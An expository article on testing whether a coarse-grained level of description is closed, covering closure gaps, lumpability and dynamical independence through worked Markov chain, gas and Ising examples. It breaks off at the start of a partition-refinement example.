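# Informational, causal and computational closure: how to test whether a level of description is self-contained

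## What it means for a level of description to be self-contained

People describe most systems at more than one level of detail. An engineer can describe a running laptop by the currents in its transistors, and a programmer can describe the same laptop by the values of the variables in a script. If the script runs c = a + b, the programmer can predict c from a and b alone, and data on the currents would not improve the prediction. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) treat this relative independence from the hardware as what distinguishes software, and look for the same independence in systems that nobody designed.

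Suppose a box of gas has two halves with an opening between them, and at each step one particle, picked at random, may cross to the other side (the Ehrenfest model). With 40 particles, there are 2^40 possible lists of which particle is where, a little over a trillion, but only 41 possible values for the number of particles in the left half. You can forecast that number as well from its current value as from the full list, because the chance of a crossing depends on how many particles are on each side, not on which ones they are.

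A level of description is self-contained, or closed, when adding the full microscopic record to its own past does not improve predictions of its future. Suppose an observer of the gas notes only whether the left half holds a majority. A majority of 21 can vanish at the next step, while a majority of 35 cannot. The observer's note is the same in both cases, so the full list would improve the prediction, and the description is not closed. In *Dynamical independence*, Barnett and Seth (2021) expect that an arbitrarily chosen description of a complex system will almost certainly not be closed. One therefore has to test for closure, and the tests require some terms from probability and information theory.

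### Microscopic and macroscopic processes

The microscopic process X is the most detailed description of the system that we take as given, tracked over time, and X_t is its state at step t. X need not be fundamental physics. For the gas, X lists which half each particle is in and leaves out the velocities. A level of description is closed only relative to the chosen X, and it might not be closed relative to a more detailed one.

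A coarse-graining is a function f that maps each microscopic state to a less detailed one, merging some states. Counting the particles on the left is a coarse-graining of the gas. Barnett and Seth treat two functions that merge the same states as the same coarse-graining, because the labels don't matter. There are 5 ways to sort three states into groups, 52 ways for five states and 115,975 for ten, so trying them all isn't feasible for a large system.

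Applying the coarse-graining at every step gives the macroscopic process Z, where Z_t = f(X_t). For the gas, Z is the count as it changes over time. Rosas and colleagues also allow coarse-grainings of the whole past of X, such as a running average, though some of their results hold only when Z_t depends on the present state alone.

Since Z is a function of X, Z cannot change unless X changes, but X can change without changing Z. For example, if one particle moves left and another moves right, the list changes but the count does not. Philosophers call this asymmetry supervenience. Every coarse-graining has this property, so supervenience is no evidence of closure.

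A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a counter's next square depends on its current square and the die, not on how it got there. *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics* (2008) uses this property to test whether a system's states are well chosen, because a good state description should already contain all the available information about what comes next. Merging states usually destroys the property. If two states that have been merged differ in what is likely to follow them, the history of merged states can help an observer guess which of the two the system is in, so the present merged state no longer contains all the information useful for prediction.

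### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before seeing it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y, on average, after learning X. For example, the roll of a fair die determines whether the roll is even, so the mutual information between the roll and its parity is 1 bit, the whole entropy of the parity. Learning the parity also reduces uncertainty about the roll by 1 bit, from 2.58 bits to 1.58.

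Conditional mutual information is what X still adds about Y for someone who already knows a third variable W:

I(X;Y|W) = H(Y|W) − H(Y|X,W).

Today's temperature in Fahrenheit carries information about tomorrow's weather, but it adds nothing for someone who has read the same temperature in Celsius. Knowing a third variable W can also increase the information two variables carry about each other. Two independent fair coin flips carry no information about each other, but for someone who knows whether they match, seeing one reveals the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

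The data-processing inequality states that a function of X never carries more information about Y than X does: I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, a blurred copy of a photograph of a number plate is no better for identifying the car than the sharp original. The past of Z is a function of the past of X, so it carries no more information about the future of Z than the past of X does. A level is closed when the two pasts carry the same amount of information about the future of Z.

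### Prediction, control and computation

Rosas and colleagues distinguish informational, causal and computational closure, and each comes with a different promise.

Informational closure holds when, once one knows the past of Z, the microscopic past does not help predict Z at the next step or any later one. The prediction can still be poor. Suppose that part of a system is pure noise, such as a fresh coin toss at every step. A description that keeps only the tosses is informationally closed, since neither its own past nor anything else in the system helps predict the next toss. At the other extreme, a description can be perfectly predictable, as in Barnett and Seth's example of a galaxy described by the average position and total momentum of its stars. Newtonian mechanics lets one forecast both without data on any single star, but, as they point out, this follows trivially from conservation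 laws.

When Z is causally closed, setting Z gives as much control over Z's future as setting every detail of X. For example, to control the future number of particles in the left half of the box, one needs only to set the current number, and can leave to chance which particles make it up. The formal definition compares two ways of grouping past histories by what they predict, and the resulting groups are called causal states. Rosas and colleagues note that causal closure describes the effects of real interventions only if X captures the system fully. If X leaves something out, causal closure amounts to a best guess about causes from the available data.

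Computational closure applies to a process viewed as a machine that moves between internal states as inputs arrive, as a lift does when people press its buttons. An observer who cannot tell some of the inputs apart generally cannot work out which state the machine will enter next. The observer's coarser description is computationally closed if the internal states can also be merged so that what the observer sees of the inputs determines every move between merged states. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a machine made of two independent machines, where each input has one part for each. An observer who sees only the first part of every input can still follow the first machine exactly. Closure of this kind should let someone write down part of a system's computation and run it without the rest.

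Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure when Z_t depends only on the present state X_t. The converse is false, because a computationally closed level can still leave out microscopic detail that would improve predictions. The equivalence of prediction and control is less surprising given that causal closure is itself defined using conditional probabilities.

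Real systems may satisfy these conditions only partly. Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* gives the example of the heart, whose muscle cells work together as a pump despite large differences between cells in gene activity and protein concentrations. Many mutations also make no difference to health. But a change to a single letter of DNA is sometimes catastrophic, and a description of the body that omits the genes will then fail to predict the harm. It therefore makes sense to ask how far a level is from closure as well as whether it is closed.

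Much of this literature calls closed levels "emergent". Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, defines the word as informationally closed. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, however, takes an emergent property to be one that the parts of a system lack, and finds it unclear how the closures relate to this kind of novelty. One can test a description for closure without settling what "emergent" means.

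### A chain with three states

A very small system is enough to carry out every test by hand. Rosas and colleagues use a Markov chain X with states a, b and c, and a coarse-grained variable Z that is 0 when X is a or b and 1 when X is c. If X runs through a, b, c, c, a, then Z runs through 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The path b, a, c, c, b gives the same Z, so someone who sees only Z can't tell the two paths apart.

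We still need to choose the transition probabilities. For the current state at the left of its row, each cell below gives the probabilities that the next state is a, b or c, in that order.

| Current state | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | .45 .45 .10 | .45 .45 .10 | .45 .45 .10 |
| b | .25 .25 .50 | .25 .25 .50 | .45 .45 .10 |
| c | .25 .25 .50 | .10 .10 .80 | .10 .10 .80 |

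Variant 2 changes only the row for c in variant 1, making the chain more likely to stay in c. Variant 3 keeps that change and makes the row for b equal to the row for a.

In every row, the probabilities of moving to a and to b are equal. After at least one step, an observer who sees Z = 0 should therefore consider a and b equally likely, whatever the earlier values of Z. In variants 1 and 2, the chain moves to c with probability 0.1 from a and 0.5 from b. In variant 3, the probability is 0.1 from either state.

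### Where the criteria come from

The oldest strand is the theory of lumpability, which concerns when a Markov chain is still Markov after some of its states are merged. Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (second edition, 1976) sets out the conditions. In physics, Crutchfield and Young's *Inferring statistical complexity* (1989) used what are now known as causal states, classes of past histories that give the same probabilities for the future. Informational closure began as a way to measure how autonomous an organism is from its surroundings. *Information and closure in systems theory* (2006), by Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, counts a system as closed when knowing its environment's past doesn't help predict the system beyond what its own past does. A system with no connection to its environment passes trivially, so the paper also defines a stricter, non-trivial version.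 Later authors applied the idea to macroscopic and microscopic levels instead of system and environment. Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) compared four proposals for defining a closed description precisely, and Rosas and colleagues credit them with results that already imply the equivalence of informational and causal closure for Markov chains and coarse-grainings of the present state. Barnett and Seth renamed the condition dynamical independence, measured departures from it in bits, and added a numerical search for descriptions that come close to it. The 2024 framework of Rosas and colleagues connects informational closure to causal states and lumpability. Rosas has since offered a reason why closed levels exist: if the dynamics of a Markov process respect a group of symmetries, merging the states that the symmetries map onto one another always gives an informationally closed level.

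### Features in neural networks

The same question arises inside artificial neural networks, where X can run from layer to layer instead of from moment to moment. A layer is one stage of the network's computation, and its activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. Researchers usually interpret this vector in terms of features, which are properties that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. They usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A network can represent more features than that space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then overlap, so a measurement of one feature's strength includes contributions from other active features. This effect is called interference. To find the features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that reconstructs the activation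 vector from a few active features out of a large dictionary. The resulting list of active features is a function of the activation vector, so it is a candidate for Z. But the network's next layer operates on the original vector, which includes the interference and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the part it failed to reconstruct affects which features become active later, the feature description is not closed, even if each feature is easy to interpret.

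## Measuring how much the microscopic state adds to prediction

The closure gap is the information, in bits, that the microscopic past gives about the future of Z beyond what the past of Z already gives. Let X⁻ stand for the history of X up to and including step t, Z⁻ for the history of Z over the same period, and Z⁺ for the next L values of Z. In the definition that Rosas and colleagues use, Z is informationally closed when

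I(X⁻; Z⁺ | Z⁻) = 0 for every L.

The left-hand side is the closure gap. For the particle count in the box of gas, the gap is zero.

The definition covers every L, but checking the next step is enough if the check uses the full past of Z and succeeds at every t. You can forecast two values of Z by forecasting the first, and then the second given the first. By assumption, X⁻ does not improve the first forecast. The longer microscopic history available one step later includes X⁻ and does not improve the second forecast, so X⁻ alone can't improve it either. The same argument extends to any L.

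### The gap as a difference and as a divergence

The chain rule for mutual information splits what two variables jointly reveal about a third. One part is what the first reveals alone, and the other is what the second adds once the first is known:

I(X⁻, Z⁻; Z⁺) = I(Z⁻; Z⁺) + I(X⁻; Z⁺ | Z⁻).

The last term is the closure gap, so the gap equals I(X⁻, Z⁻; Z⁺) − I(Z⁻; Z⁺). Anyone who has X⁻ can work out Z⁻ from it, so the pair (X⁻, Z⁻) carries no more information than X⁻ alone. This leaves

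gap = I(X⁻; Z⁺) − I(Z⁻; Z⁺).

By the data-processing inequality, the difference is never negative.

One can also compare the forecasts themselves. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a forecast q is from the true probabilities p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)].

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Each mutual information above is the entropy of Z⁺ minus a conditional entropy, so the gap is also H(Z⁺|Z⁻) − H(Z⁺|X⁻). A conditional entropy is the average of −log₂ of a conditional probability, and subtracting one average from the other gives

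gap = E{ log₂ [ p(Z⁺|X⁻) / p(Z⁺|Z⁻) ] },

where E is the average over everything that can happen. If we hold one microscopic history fixed and average over the futures that can follow it, we get the divergence between the microscopic and macroscopic forecasts for that history. The gap is the average of these divergences over all histories.

The gap is an average of non-negative numbers, so it is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero. As Rosas points out, closure therefore means that the two forecasts agree for essentially every history, not just on average. A small positive gap still allows large errors for rare histories. If the macroscopic forecast is off by 5 bits for histories that occur once in 10,000 steps, those histories add only 0.0005 bits to the gap.

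### The gap in the three-state chain

The chain with states a, b and c is Markov, so the present state X_t contains everything in X⁻ that is useful for prediction. To compute the gap, we need the stationary weights, the long-run fractions of time the chain spends in each state. The weights of a and b are equal because every row of the transition matrix gives them equal probabilities. In variant 1, the chain leaves c with probability 0.5 and enters it with probability 0.1 from a and 0.5 from b. Entries and exits must balance, so the weight of c is 1.2 times that of a, and the weights of a, b and c are .3125, .3125 and .375.

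An observer who sees Z = 0 considers a and b equally likely and forecasts a move to c with probability 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. At Z = 1 the forecast is 0.5. Averaged over time, this observer's uncertainty about the next value of Z is 0.926 bits. For an observer who sees X, it is 0.834 bits, because the outcome is fairly predictable when X = a. The gap is the difference, 0.092 bits.

Averaging the divergences gives the same answer. From a, the macroscopic forecast is 0.3 and the true probability is 0.1, a divergence of 0.168 bits. From b, the forecast is the same but the true probability is 0.5, a divergence of 0.126 bits. From c, the forecasts agree, so the divergence is zero. Weighting the first two divergences by 0.3125 each and adding them gives 0.092 bits.

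| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary weights of a, b, c | .3125, .3125, .375 | .2, .2, .6 | 1/3 each |
| Probability that Z is 1 next, given Z = 0 | .3 | .3 | .1 |
| Probability that Z is 1 next, given Z = 1 | .5 | .8 | .8 |
| Bits that Z carries about its next value | 0.029 | 0.185 | 0.365 |
| Bits that X carries about the next value of Z | 0.120 | 0.244 | 0.365 |
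| Closure gap in bits, before rounding the rows above | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0 |

Variant 2 has the same rows for a and b as variant 1, so in both the macroscopic forecast loses an average of 0.147 bits when Z is 0. The gap is smaller in variant 2 only because Z is 0 40% of the time instead of 62.5%. The gap therefore depends on how often the system visits the states that the description groups together, and the same system's gap could change under conditions that alter those frequencies.

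Predicting further ahead doesn't increase the gap in this chain. If Z is 0 at the next step, a and b will be equally likely, whichever state the chain is in now. The present microscopic state therefore helps predict the next value of Z but adds nothing about later values once the next one is known.

### A level can lack memory and still not be closed

In all three variants, Z is itself a Markov chain. Its earlier values never help an observer tell a from b, so the forecast depends only on the present value. Yet variants 1 and 2 are not closed, so an analyst who finds no memory in the macroscopic data can't conclude from that data alone that the level is closed.

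The implication does hold in the other direction, if X is Markov and the microscopic state adds nothing to the *present* value of Z. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, derive it from an identity:

I(Z_{t+1}; X_t | Z_t) = I(Z_{t+1}; earlier values of Z | Z_t) + I(Z_{t+1}; X_t | Z⁻).

The left-hand side measures how much knowing the microscopic state improves prediction over knowing only the present value of Z. The identity splits this improvement into the memory of Z, which is what its earlier values add, and the one-step closure gap. Neither part can be negative, so if the total is zero, Z has no memory and is closed. But Z can have no memory and still have a positive closure gap, as in variants 1 and 2.

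Rosas and colleagues adapt an extreme case from Pfante and colleagues with four microscopic states, each of which can be read as a record of two fair coin tosses, the current one and the next. Z shows only the current toss, so on its own it behaves like a fair coin with no memory. But the microscopic state determines the next toss exactly, so the gap is 1 bit, the maximum for one step of a two-valued process. This example shows that a Markovian coarse-grained variable can fail Barnett and Seth's criterion for closure, contrary to their remark that it would satisfy the criterion automatically. Chains like this one are weakly lumpable, meaning that the merged process is Markovian for at least one starting distribution, but not necessarily for all.

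### Constants, noise and non-trivial closure

Suppose that Z is the number 1 at every step. There is no uncertainty about its future, so neither its own past nor the microscopic past can reduce it, and the gap is 0 − 0. For pure noise the gap is also 0 − 0. (The coin in the four-state example fails because the microscopic state already contains the next toss.)

To exclude such trivial cases, one can adapt the stricter version of closure that Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues defined for a system and its environment. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, give the measure of this non-trivial informational closure, for a system Y in an environment E, as

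I(Y_{t+1}; E_t) − I(Y_{t+1}; E_t | Y_t).

The first term is how much information the environment provides about the system's next state, and the second is how much it still provides once the system's present state is known. The system is non-trivially closed if the first term is positive and the second is zero. For example, an accurate wall clock is non-trivially closed with respect to the sun. The sun's position helps predict what the clock will show in a minute, but not for someone who can see the clock now.

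*Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020) credits Bertschinger and colleagues with the idea that this measure may capture modelling in general, whether or not the system contains explicit representations. But a system can also score well by copying another. A station display that repeats a master clock's signal can be predicted from its own present reading as well as the master clock can from its own, even though the display's earlier readings do not cause its later ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that this kind of closure does not show what causes what.

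We can apply the measure to levels of description by replacing the environment with X. If the present states contain all the useful history, the second term is then the one-step gap, and by the difference form the whole expression reduces to I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t), the information that Z carries about its own next value. This is zero for a constant and for pure noise, and 0.029, 0.185 and 0.365 bits for the three variants of the chain. A positive value doesn't establish closure, since variant 2 scores 0.185 but has a gap of 0.059. It therefore makes sense to report both the gap and the self-prediction.

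*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) sets a stricter condition, requiring that even the next microscopic state add nothing about the next macroscopic state. For a coarse-graining, the next microscopic state fixes the next value of Z, so the condition holds only if Z already determines its own next value with certainty. This rules out noise, but it also rules out the particle count in the gas, and a constant still passes. Rosas and colleagues instead identify trivial levels from their causal states.

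### Dynamical independence and the search for closed levels

Barnett and Seth arrive at informational closure through transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one process improves predictions of another beyond the second process's own past. From X to Z, it is

T(X→Z) = H(Z_{t+1} | Z⁻) − H(Z_{t+1} | X⁻, Z⁻).

This is the closure gap for L = 1. Z is dynamically independent of X when the transfer entropy is zero. If an environment also influences the system, Barnett and Seth include the environment's past in both conditioning sets. For example, a room's temperature depends on the weather outside, so the test is whether the positions of the air molecules improve a forecast that already uses the temperature and the weather.

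They work out the details for linear systems. Here the microscopic state is a list of n numbers, such as the voltages at n electrodes, and each new list is a weighted sum of the last p lists plus fresh noise:

X_t = A₁X_{t−1} + … + A_pX_{t−p} + ε_t.

The coarse-graining is also linear, Z_t = WX_t, where the matrix W produces m weighted sums of the n numbers. Let the rows of a second matrix U span the directions perpendicular to the rows of W. Moving X along these directions leaves Z unchanged. Z is then exactly dynamically independent when

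W A_k Uᵀ = 0 for every lag k from 1 to p.

In other words, a change in X that doesn't affect Z now must not affect it later either. Suppose that the next value of each of two variables is half its present value plus a fifth of the other's, plus some noise. The sum of the two is closed, because its next value is 0.7 times its present value plus noise, however the sum is divided between them. The first variable alone is not closed, because its next value also depends on the second.

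For cases in between, Barnett and Seth use Granger causality, which is equivalent to transfer entropy if the noise is normally distributed:

F = log ( |W V Wᵀ| / |W Σ Wᵀ| ).

Here V is the covariance matrix of the errors in predicting X_t from the past of Z, Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors in predicting X_t from the past of X, and the bars denote determinants. When Z is a single number, F is the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance in predicting Z from its own past to the error variance in predicting Z from the past of X.

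Comparing the number of equations with the number of free parameters suggests how rare exact closure is. The condition on W and U gives p × m(n − m) equations, while W has m(n − m) free parameters. With one lag, the two numbers are equal, so we would expect solutions for every m, although some may involve complex numbers, which makes them unusable. With two or more lags, there are more equations than parameters, so a typical system has no exactly closed linear description. Barnett and Seth therefore search for the descriptions with the smallest F at each m, and treat near-closure as informative too.

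Barnett and Seth's search starts from a random W, changes it slightly, keeps the new version if F has not increased, and repeats. They tested it on a simulated system of nine variables with seven lags, built from three groups. Variables 1 and 2 received no influence from the others, variables 3 to 6 received some from variable 1, and variables 7 to 9 received some from variable 4. In 100 runs for each m from 1 to 8, the search found exactly closed descriptions only at m = 2 and m = 6, which correspond to the first group and to the first two groups together. Many runs stopped at a local optimum, a W that no small change could improve but that was not the best available. Barnett and Seth include these local optima in their account of the system. On one workstation, they could handle about 20 variables in under a day, or about 100 if they first minimised a substitute for F that takes less computation.

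This is a good check of the search because the test system's structure is known, but it is an easy case because both the system and the candidate descriptions are linear. A linear search can miss a closed description that is a nonlinear function of X.

### Estimating the gap from data

For most real systems, nobody knows the transition probabilities, so one has to estimate the gap from a record of X. A direct way is to use log loss, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −log₂ q for assigning probability q to what then happened. If an event occurs, the penalty is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and 0.15 bits for a forecast of 90%. The conditional entropy H(Z_{t+1}|Z⁻) is the lowest average loss possible using the macroscopic past, and H(Z_{t+1}|X⁻) is the lowest possible using the microscopic past. The one-step gap is the difference between the two.

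1. Divide the record into long unbroken blocks, and set some of them aside. Setting aside scattered single steps would be a mistake, because neighbouring steps resemble each other.
2. On the remaining blocks, fit a predictor of the next value of Z from the last k values of Z.
3. On the same blocks, fit a predictor of the next value of Z from the microscopic history.
4. Compute the average log loss of both predictors on the blocks set aside, and subtract the microscopic loss from the macroscopic loss.

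On a long record of variant 1, the two losses should approach 0.926 and 0.834 bits.

A fitted predictor rarely reaches the minimum. Its expected loss is the conditional entropy plus the average divergence between the true probabilities and its forecasts, and this second part is its excess loss. The procedure therefore estimates

true gap + excess loss of the macroscopic predictor − excess loss of the microscopic predictor.

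A weak microscopic predictor makes a level look closed. If the predictor for variant 1 can't distinguish a from b, its loss is also 0.926 bits and the estimated gap is zero. This error is easy to make, because X usually has far more variables than Z and the useful detail may be hard to find. One precaution is to also give the microscopic predictor the history of Z, which is legitimate because Z is a function of X. Another is to run the procedure on a simulated system of similar size with a known gap. The true gap can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate suggests that the microscopic predictor is poor. An estimate near zero shows only that using X hasn't improved prediction with the predictors tried so far.

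Using too short a macroscopic history has the opposite effect and makes a closed level look open. Rosas and colleagues describe a system that cycles through the states a, b, c and d, with a coarse-graining that maps the first two to A and the last two to B. This produces the macroscopic sequence AABBAABB and so on. Given only the present letter, A and B are equally likely to come next, while the microscopic state determines which one does, so the estimated gap with k = 1 is one bit. With k = 2, the macroscopic history also determines the next letter, and the gap disappears. In terms of the identity of Atay and colleagues, the whole bit at k = 1 came from memory.

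A longer history does not always reduce the estimate to zero. In another four-state chain from Rosas and colleagues, the estimate would be about 0.185 bits with k = 1 and 0.181 bits with k = 2, and increasing k further would not reduce it. In practice, one can increase k until the macroscopic predictor's loss stops falling.

Small samples bias the estimate in a direction that depends on the method. If we estimate the probabilities by counting how often each outcome followed each state, and compute the gap from the same data, chance differences between merged states look like useful detail and inflate the gap. By a standard approximation, a closed two-valued description of 1,000 microscopic states, observed for 10,000 steps, would show a spurious gap of about 0.07 bits, nearly as large as the real gap in variant 1. Measuring the loss on held-out data removes this bias but tends to introduce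 the opposite one. The microscopic predictor has more probabilities to estimate, so it usually fits more noise, which raises its loss on new data and makes the gap look too small.

Barnett and Seth propose to infer dynamical independence when the usual significance test fails to reject the hypothesis of zero dependence. With little data, the test rarely rejects that hypothesis even when it is false, so a level of description can pass because the record is short. A confidence interval for how much the microscopic state adds to prediction is more informative, because a short record then gives a wide interval instead of a pass.

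For large systems, adding up the information each part gives about the future of Z can't replace a predictor that uses the joint microscopic state. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026), which concerns a different measure of emergence, points out that such sums count shared information several times. If ten sensors all record the same signal, the sum is ten times too large. The sum can also be too small, because it misses information that is present only in combinations of parts, as when Z's next value depends on whether two coins match. A longer record doesn't reduce either error.

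## Checking whether states can be merged without losing the dynamics

If X is a Markov chain and you know its transition probabilities, you can test a coarse-graining exactly, using only addition. Pick two microscopic states that the coarse-graining merges. For each group of merged states, add up the probabilities of moving into that group from one of the two, and do the same for the other. If the totals match, it makes no difference to the next value of Z which of the two states the system is in. Kemeny and Snell's condition is that the totals match throughout:

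Σ p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x′), summing over all y in B,

for every group B and every two states x and x′ that share a group. Each total adds up part of a row of the transition matrix, so the usual name for it is a row sum. A chain that meets the condition is strongly lumpable with respect to the coarse-graining.

### Row sums in the three-state chain

In the chain with states a, b and c, only a and b share a group. Each row adds up to 1, so if a and b have equal probabilities of moving to c, they also have equal probabilities of staying in their group. As Rosas and colleagues point out, this leaves a single condition, p(c|a) = p(c|b). The row for c doesn't affect the test because c is alone in its group. Variants 1 and 2 fail because the probability of moving to c is 0.1 from a and 0.5 from b. Variant 3 passes, and its merged chain moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and from 1 to 0 with probability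 0.2.

In variant 3 the rows for a and b are identical, which is more than the test requires. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives a four-state chain with these rows:

| Current state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .1 | .4 | .5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | .5 | 0 | .5 |
| 3 | .5 | 0 | .2 | .3 |
| 4 | 0 | .5 | .4 | .1 |

No two rows of the transition matrix are alike, but if you merge state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, the probabilities in each row sum to 0.5 for each merged state. The merged process is equivalent to flipping a fair coin. You can't tell from it that the chain can move from state 1 to state 2 but never directly back, so a closed level can leave out a lot about the level below.

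### Strong and weak lumpability

Equivalently, a chain X is strongly lumpable if the merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution of X. If the row sums match, the forecast doesn't depend on which of the merged states the system is in, so it doesn't matter how the chain started. If the row sums differ between two merged states x and x′, the probabilities for the first step depend on whether the chain starts in x or x′, so no single set of merged transition probabilities can be right for both.

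The words "with the same transition probabilities" are necessary. If we start variant 1 in state a, the chance of moving to c is 0.1 at the first step. After that, a and b are equally likely whenever Z is 0, so the chance is 0.3. Earlier values of Z don't help the forecast at any step, but the transition probabilities depend on how the chain started.

Weak lumpability requires the merged process to be Markov for at least one starting distribution. In variants 1 and 2, any starting distribution that makes a and b equally likely works.

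Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, characterise lumpability in terms of entropy. For a Markov chain X,

H(next Z | Z) ≥ H(next Z | past of Z) ≥ H(next Z | X),

since each step to the right gives the forecaster at least as much information. Strong lumpability is equivalent to H(next Z | Z) = H(next Z | X), which makes all three equal. Weak lumpability is equivalent to H(next Z | Z) = H(next Z | past of Z). In the table, the last column is a four-state chain from the same paper, in which each of two groups, A and B, contains two states.

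| Entropy in bits | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Four-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H(next Z given Z) | 0.926 | 0.786 | 0.553 | 0.738 |
| H(next Z given past of Z) | 0.926 | 0.786 | 0.553 | 0.733 |
| H(next Z given X) | 0.834 | 0.727 | 0.553 | 0.552 |
| Lumpability | weak | weak | strong | neither |

The four-state chain fails even the weak test because its merged process has some memory. If the last two values were A then A, the chance of B next is 0.2, but if they were B then A, it is 0.1.

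These equivalences assume that the chain is in its long-run distribution, that it can get from any state to any other, and that its returns to a state aren't confined to multiples of some number of steps greater than 1. The second assumption matters most in practice, because entropies weight each state by how often the chain visits it. A state that the chain leaves for good contributes nothing to them, even if its row sums are wrong, which the row-sum test would catch.

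Strong lumpability is sufficient for informational closure but not necessary. Consider the deterministic cycle a, b, c, d, where a and b are grouped as A, and c and d as B, so that the output is AABBAABB. The row sums don't match, since a always moves to a state in A and b never does, but the level is closed for an observer who remembers two letters. The row-sum test therefore checks only whether the present value of Z is enough to predict the next one. For levels that need a longer memory, one applies the test to causal states instead.

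### Three particles in a box

We can do the whole test by hand for the gas in the two-sided box. The example has three particles, and the one picked at each step always crosses. A 1 means a particle is on the left and a 0 means it is on the right, so 110 means that the first two particles are on the left. There are eight microscopic states, and counting the particles on the left merges them into four groups.

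| State | Possible next states, each with probability 1/3 | Sum to 0 left | Sum to 1 left | Sum to 2 left | Sum to 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100, 010, 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 000, 110, 101 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 010 | 000, 110, 011 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 001 | 000, 101, 011 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 110 | 100, 010, 111 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 101 | 100, 001, 111 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
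| 011 | 010, 001, 111 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 111 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three states with one particle on the left have the same sums, and so do the three with two. The states 100 and 010 lead to different sets of states, but to the same counts with the same probabilities. With N particles, k of them on the left, the sums are k/N for losing one from the left and (N − k)/N for gaining one. If the chosen particle crosses only with probability q, every sum in the table is multiplied by q and the chance of staying put becomes 1 − q, so the sums still match.

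The sums also show that tracking only whether the left half holds a majority isn't enough, because the majority disappears at the next step with probability 2/3 from 110 but never from 111.

When there are many particles, the count discards most of the information about them. In the long run all 2^N lists are equally likely, so the list has an entropy of N bits. The count has 1.81 bits out of 3 for three particles, and about 3.7 bits out of 40 for 40 particles, by a formula Chakraborty gives for large N. The other 36.3 bits would not improve a forecast of the count.

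### Energy in the Ising model

Unlike the particles in the box, the parts of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, interact. Each of n spins points up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy is lower when interacting spins agree. Each step picks one spin at random and may flip it. The more the flip would lower the energy, the more likely it is. Rosas and colleagues take the energy as Z and conclude that it is closed, assuming that the Hamiltonian, the function that gives the energy of each state, doesn't change when spins trade places. Their example is a system in which every spin interacts equally with every other.

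The conclusion is right for that example, because the energy there depends only on the size of the majority, not on its direction. With six spins, a state with one spin up and a state with one spin down have equal energy. In both, one of the six possible flips aligns all the spins, and the other five make the majority smaller.

In a ring of six spins where each interacts only with its two neighbours, let the energy be the sum of −1 for each neighbouring pair that agrees and +1 for each that disagrees. If all spins point the same way, the energy is −6. Flipping one spin creates two disagreements, which raises the energy to −2. Flipping a block of three adjacent spins instead also gives −2, because the only disagreements are at the two ends of the block. From the state with one odd spin, the dynamics pick that spin with probability 1/6, and flipping it returns the energy to −6. From the block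 of three, no single flip lowers the energy, because flipping a spin at the edge of the block only moves the edge, and flipping one in the middle adds two disagreements. The row sums into the level −6 are therefore positive for one state and zero for the other, so the energy isn't strongly lumpable. Remembering earlier energies doesn't fix this, because after several steps at −2 an observer can't tell whether the block has grown.

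Symmetry under permutation isn't enough either. It guarantees that the number of up spins is closed, but two different numbers can give the same energy. Suppose six equally connected spins sit in an external field that favours up, and the interaction and the field both have strength 1. A state with three spins up and a state with two spins up then both have energy 3. Three different single flips lower the energy to −1 from the first state, but only two do from the second, so the row sums differ. The claim about energy holds if, in addition, states of equal energy always have majorities of equal size and behave alike, as they do without the field.

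### Finding a closed level by splitting groups

You can also find a grouping by starting from one that is too coarse and splitting it until it passes the test. Computer scientists call this partition refinement. The starting groups should separate the states you want to tell apart. If you start with every state in one group, the procedure stops at once, because a single group is trivially closed.

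Suppose that a machine has six states, that it is broken in state 6, and that its owner wants to predict breakdowns.

| Current state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .6 | .2 | .1 | .1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | .1 | .7 | .1 | 0 | .1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | .5 | .2 | .3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .6 | .2 | .2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .1 | .7 | .2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

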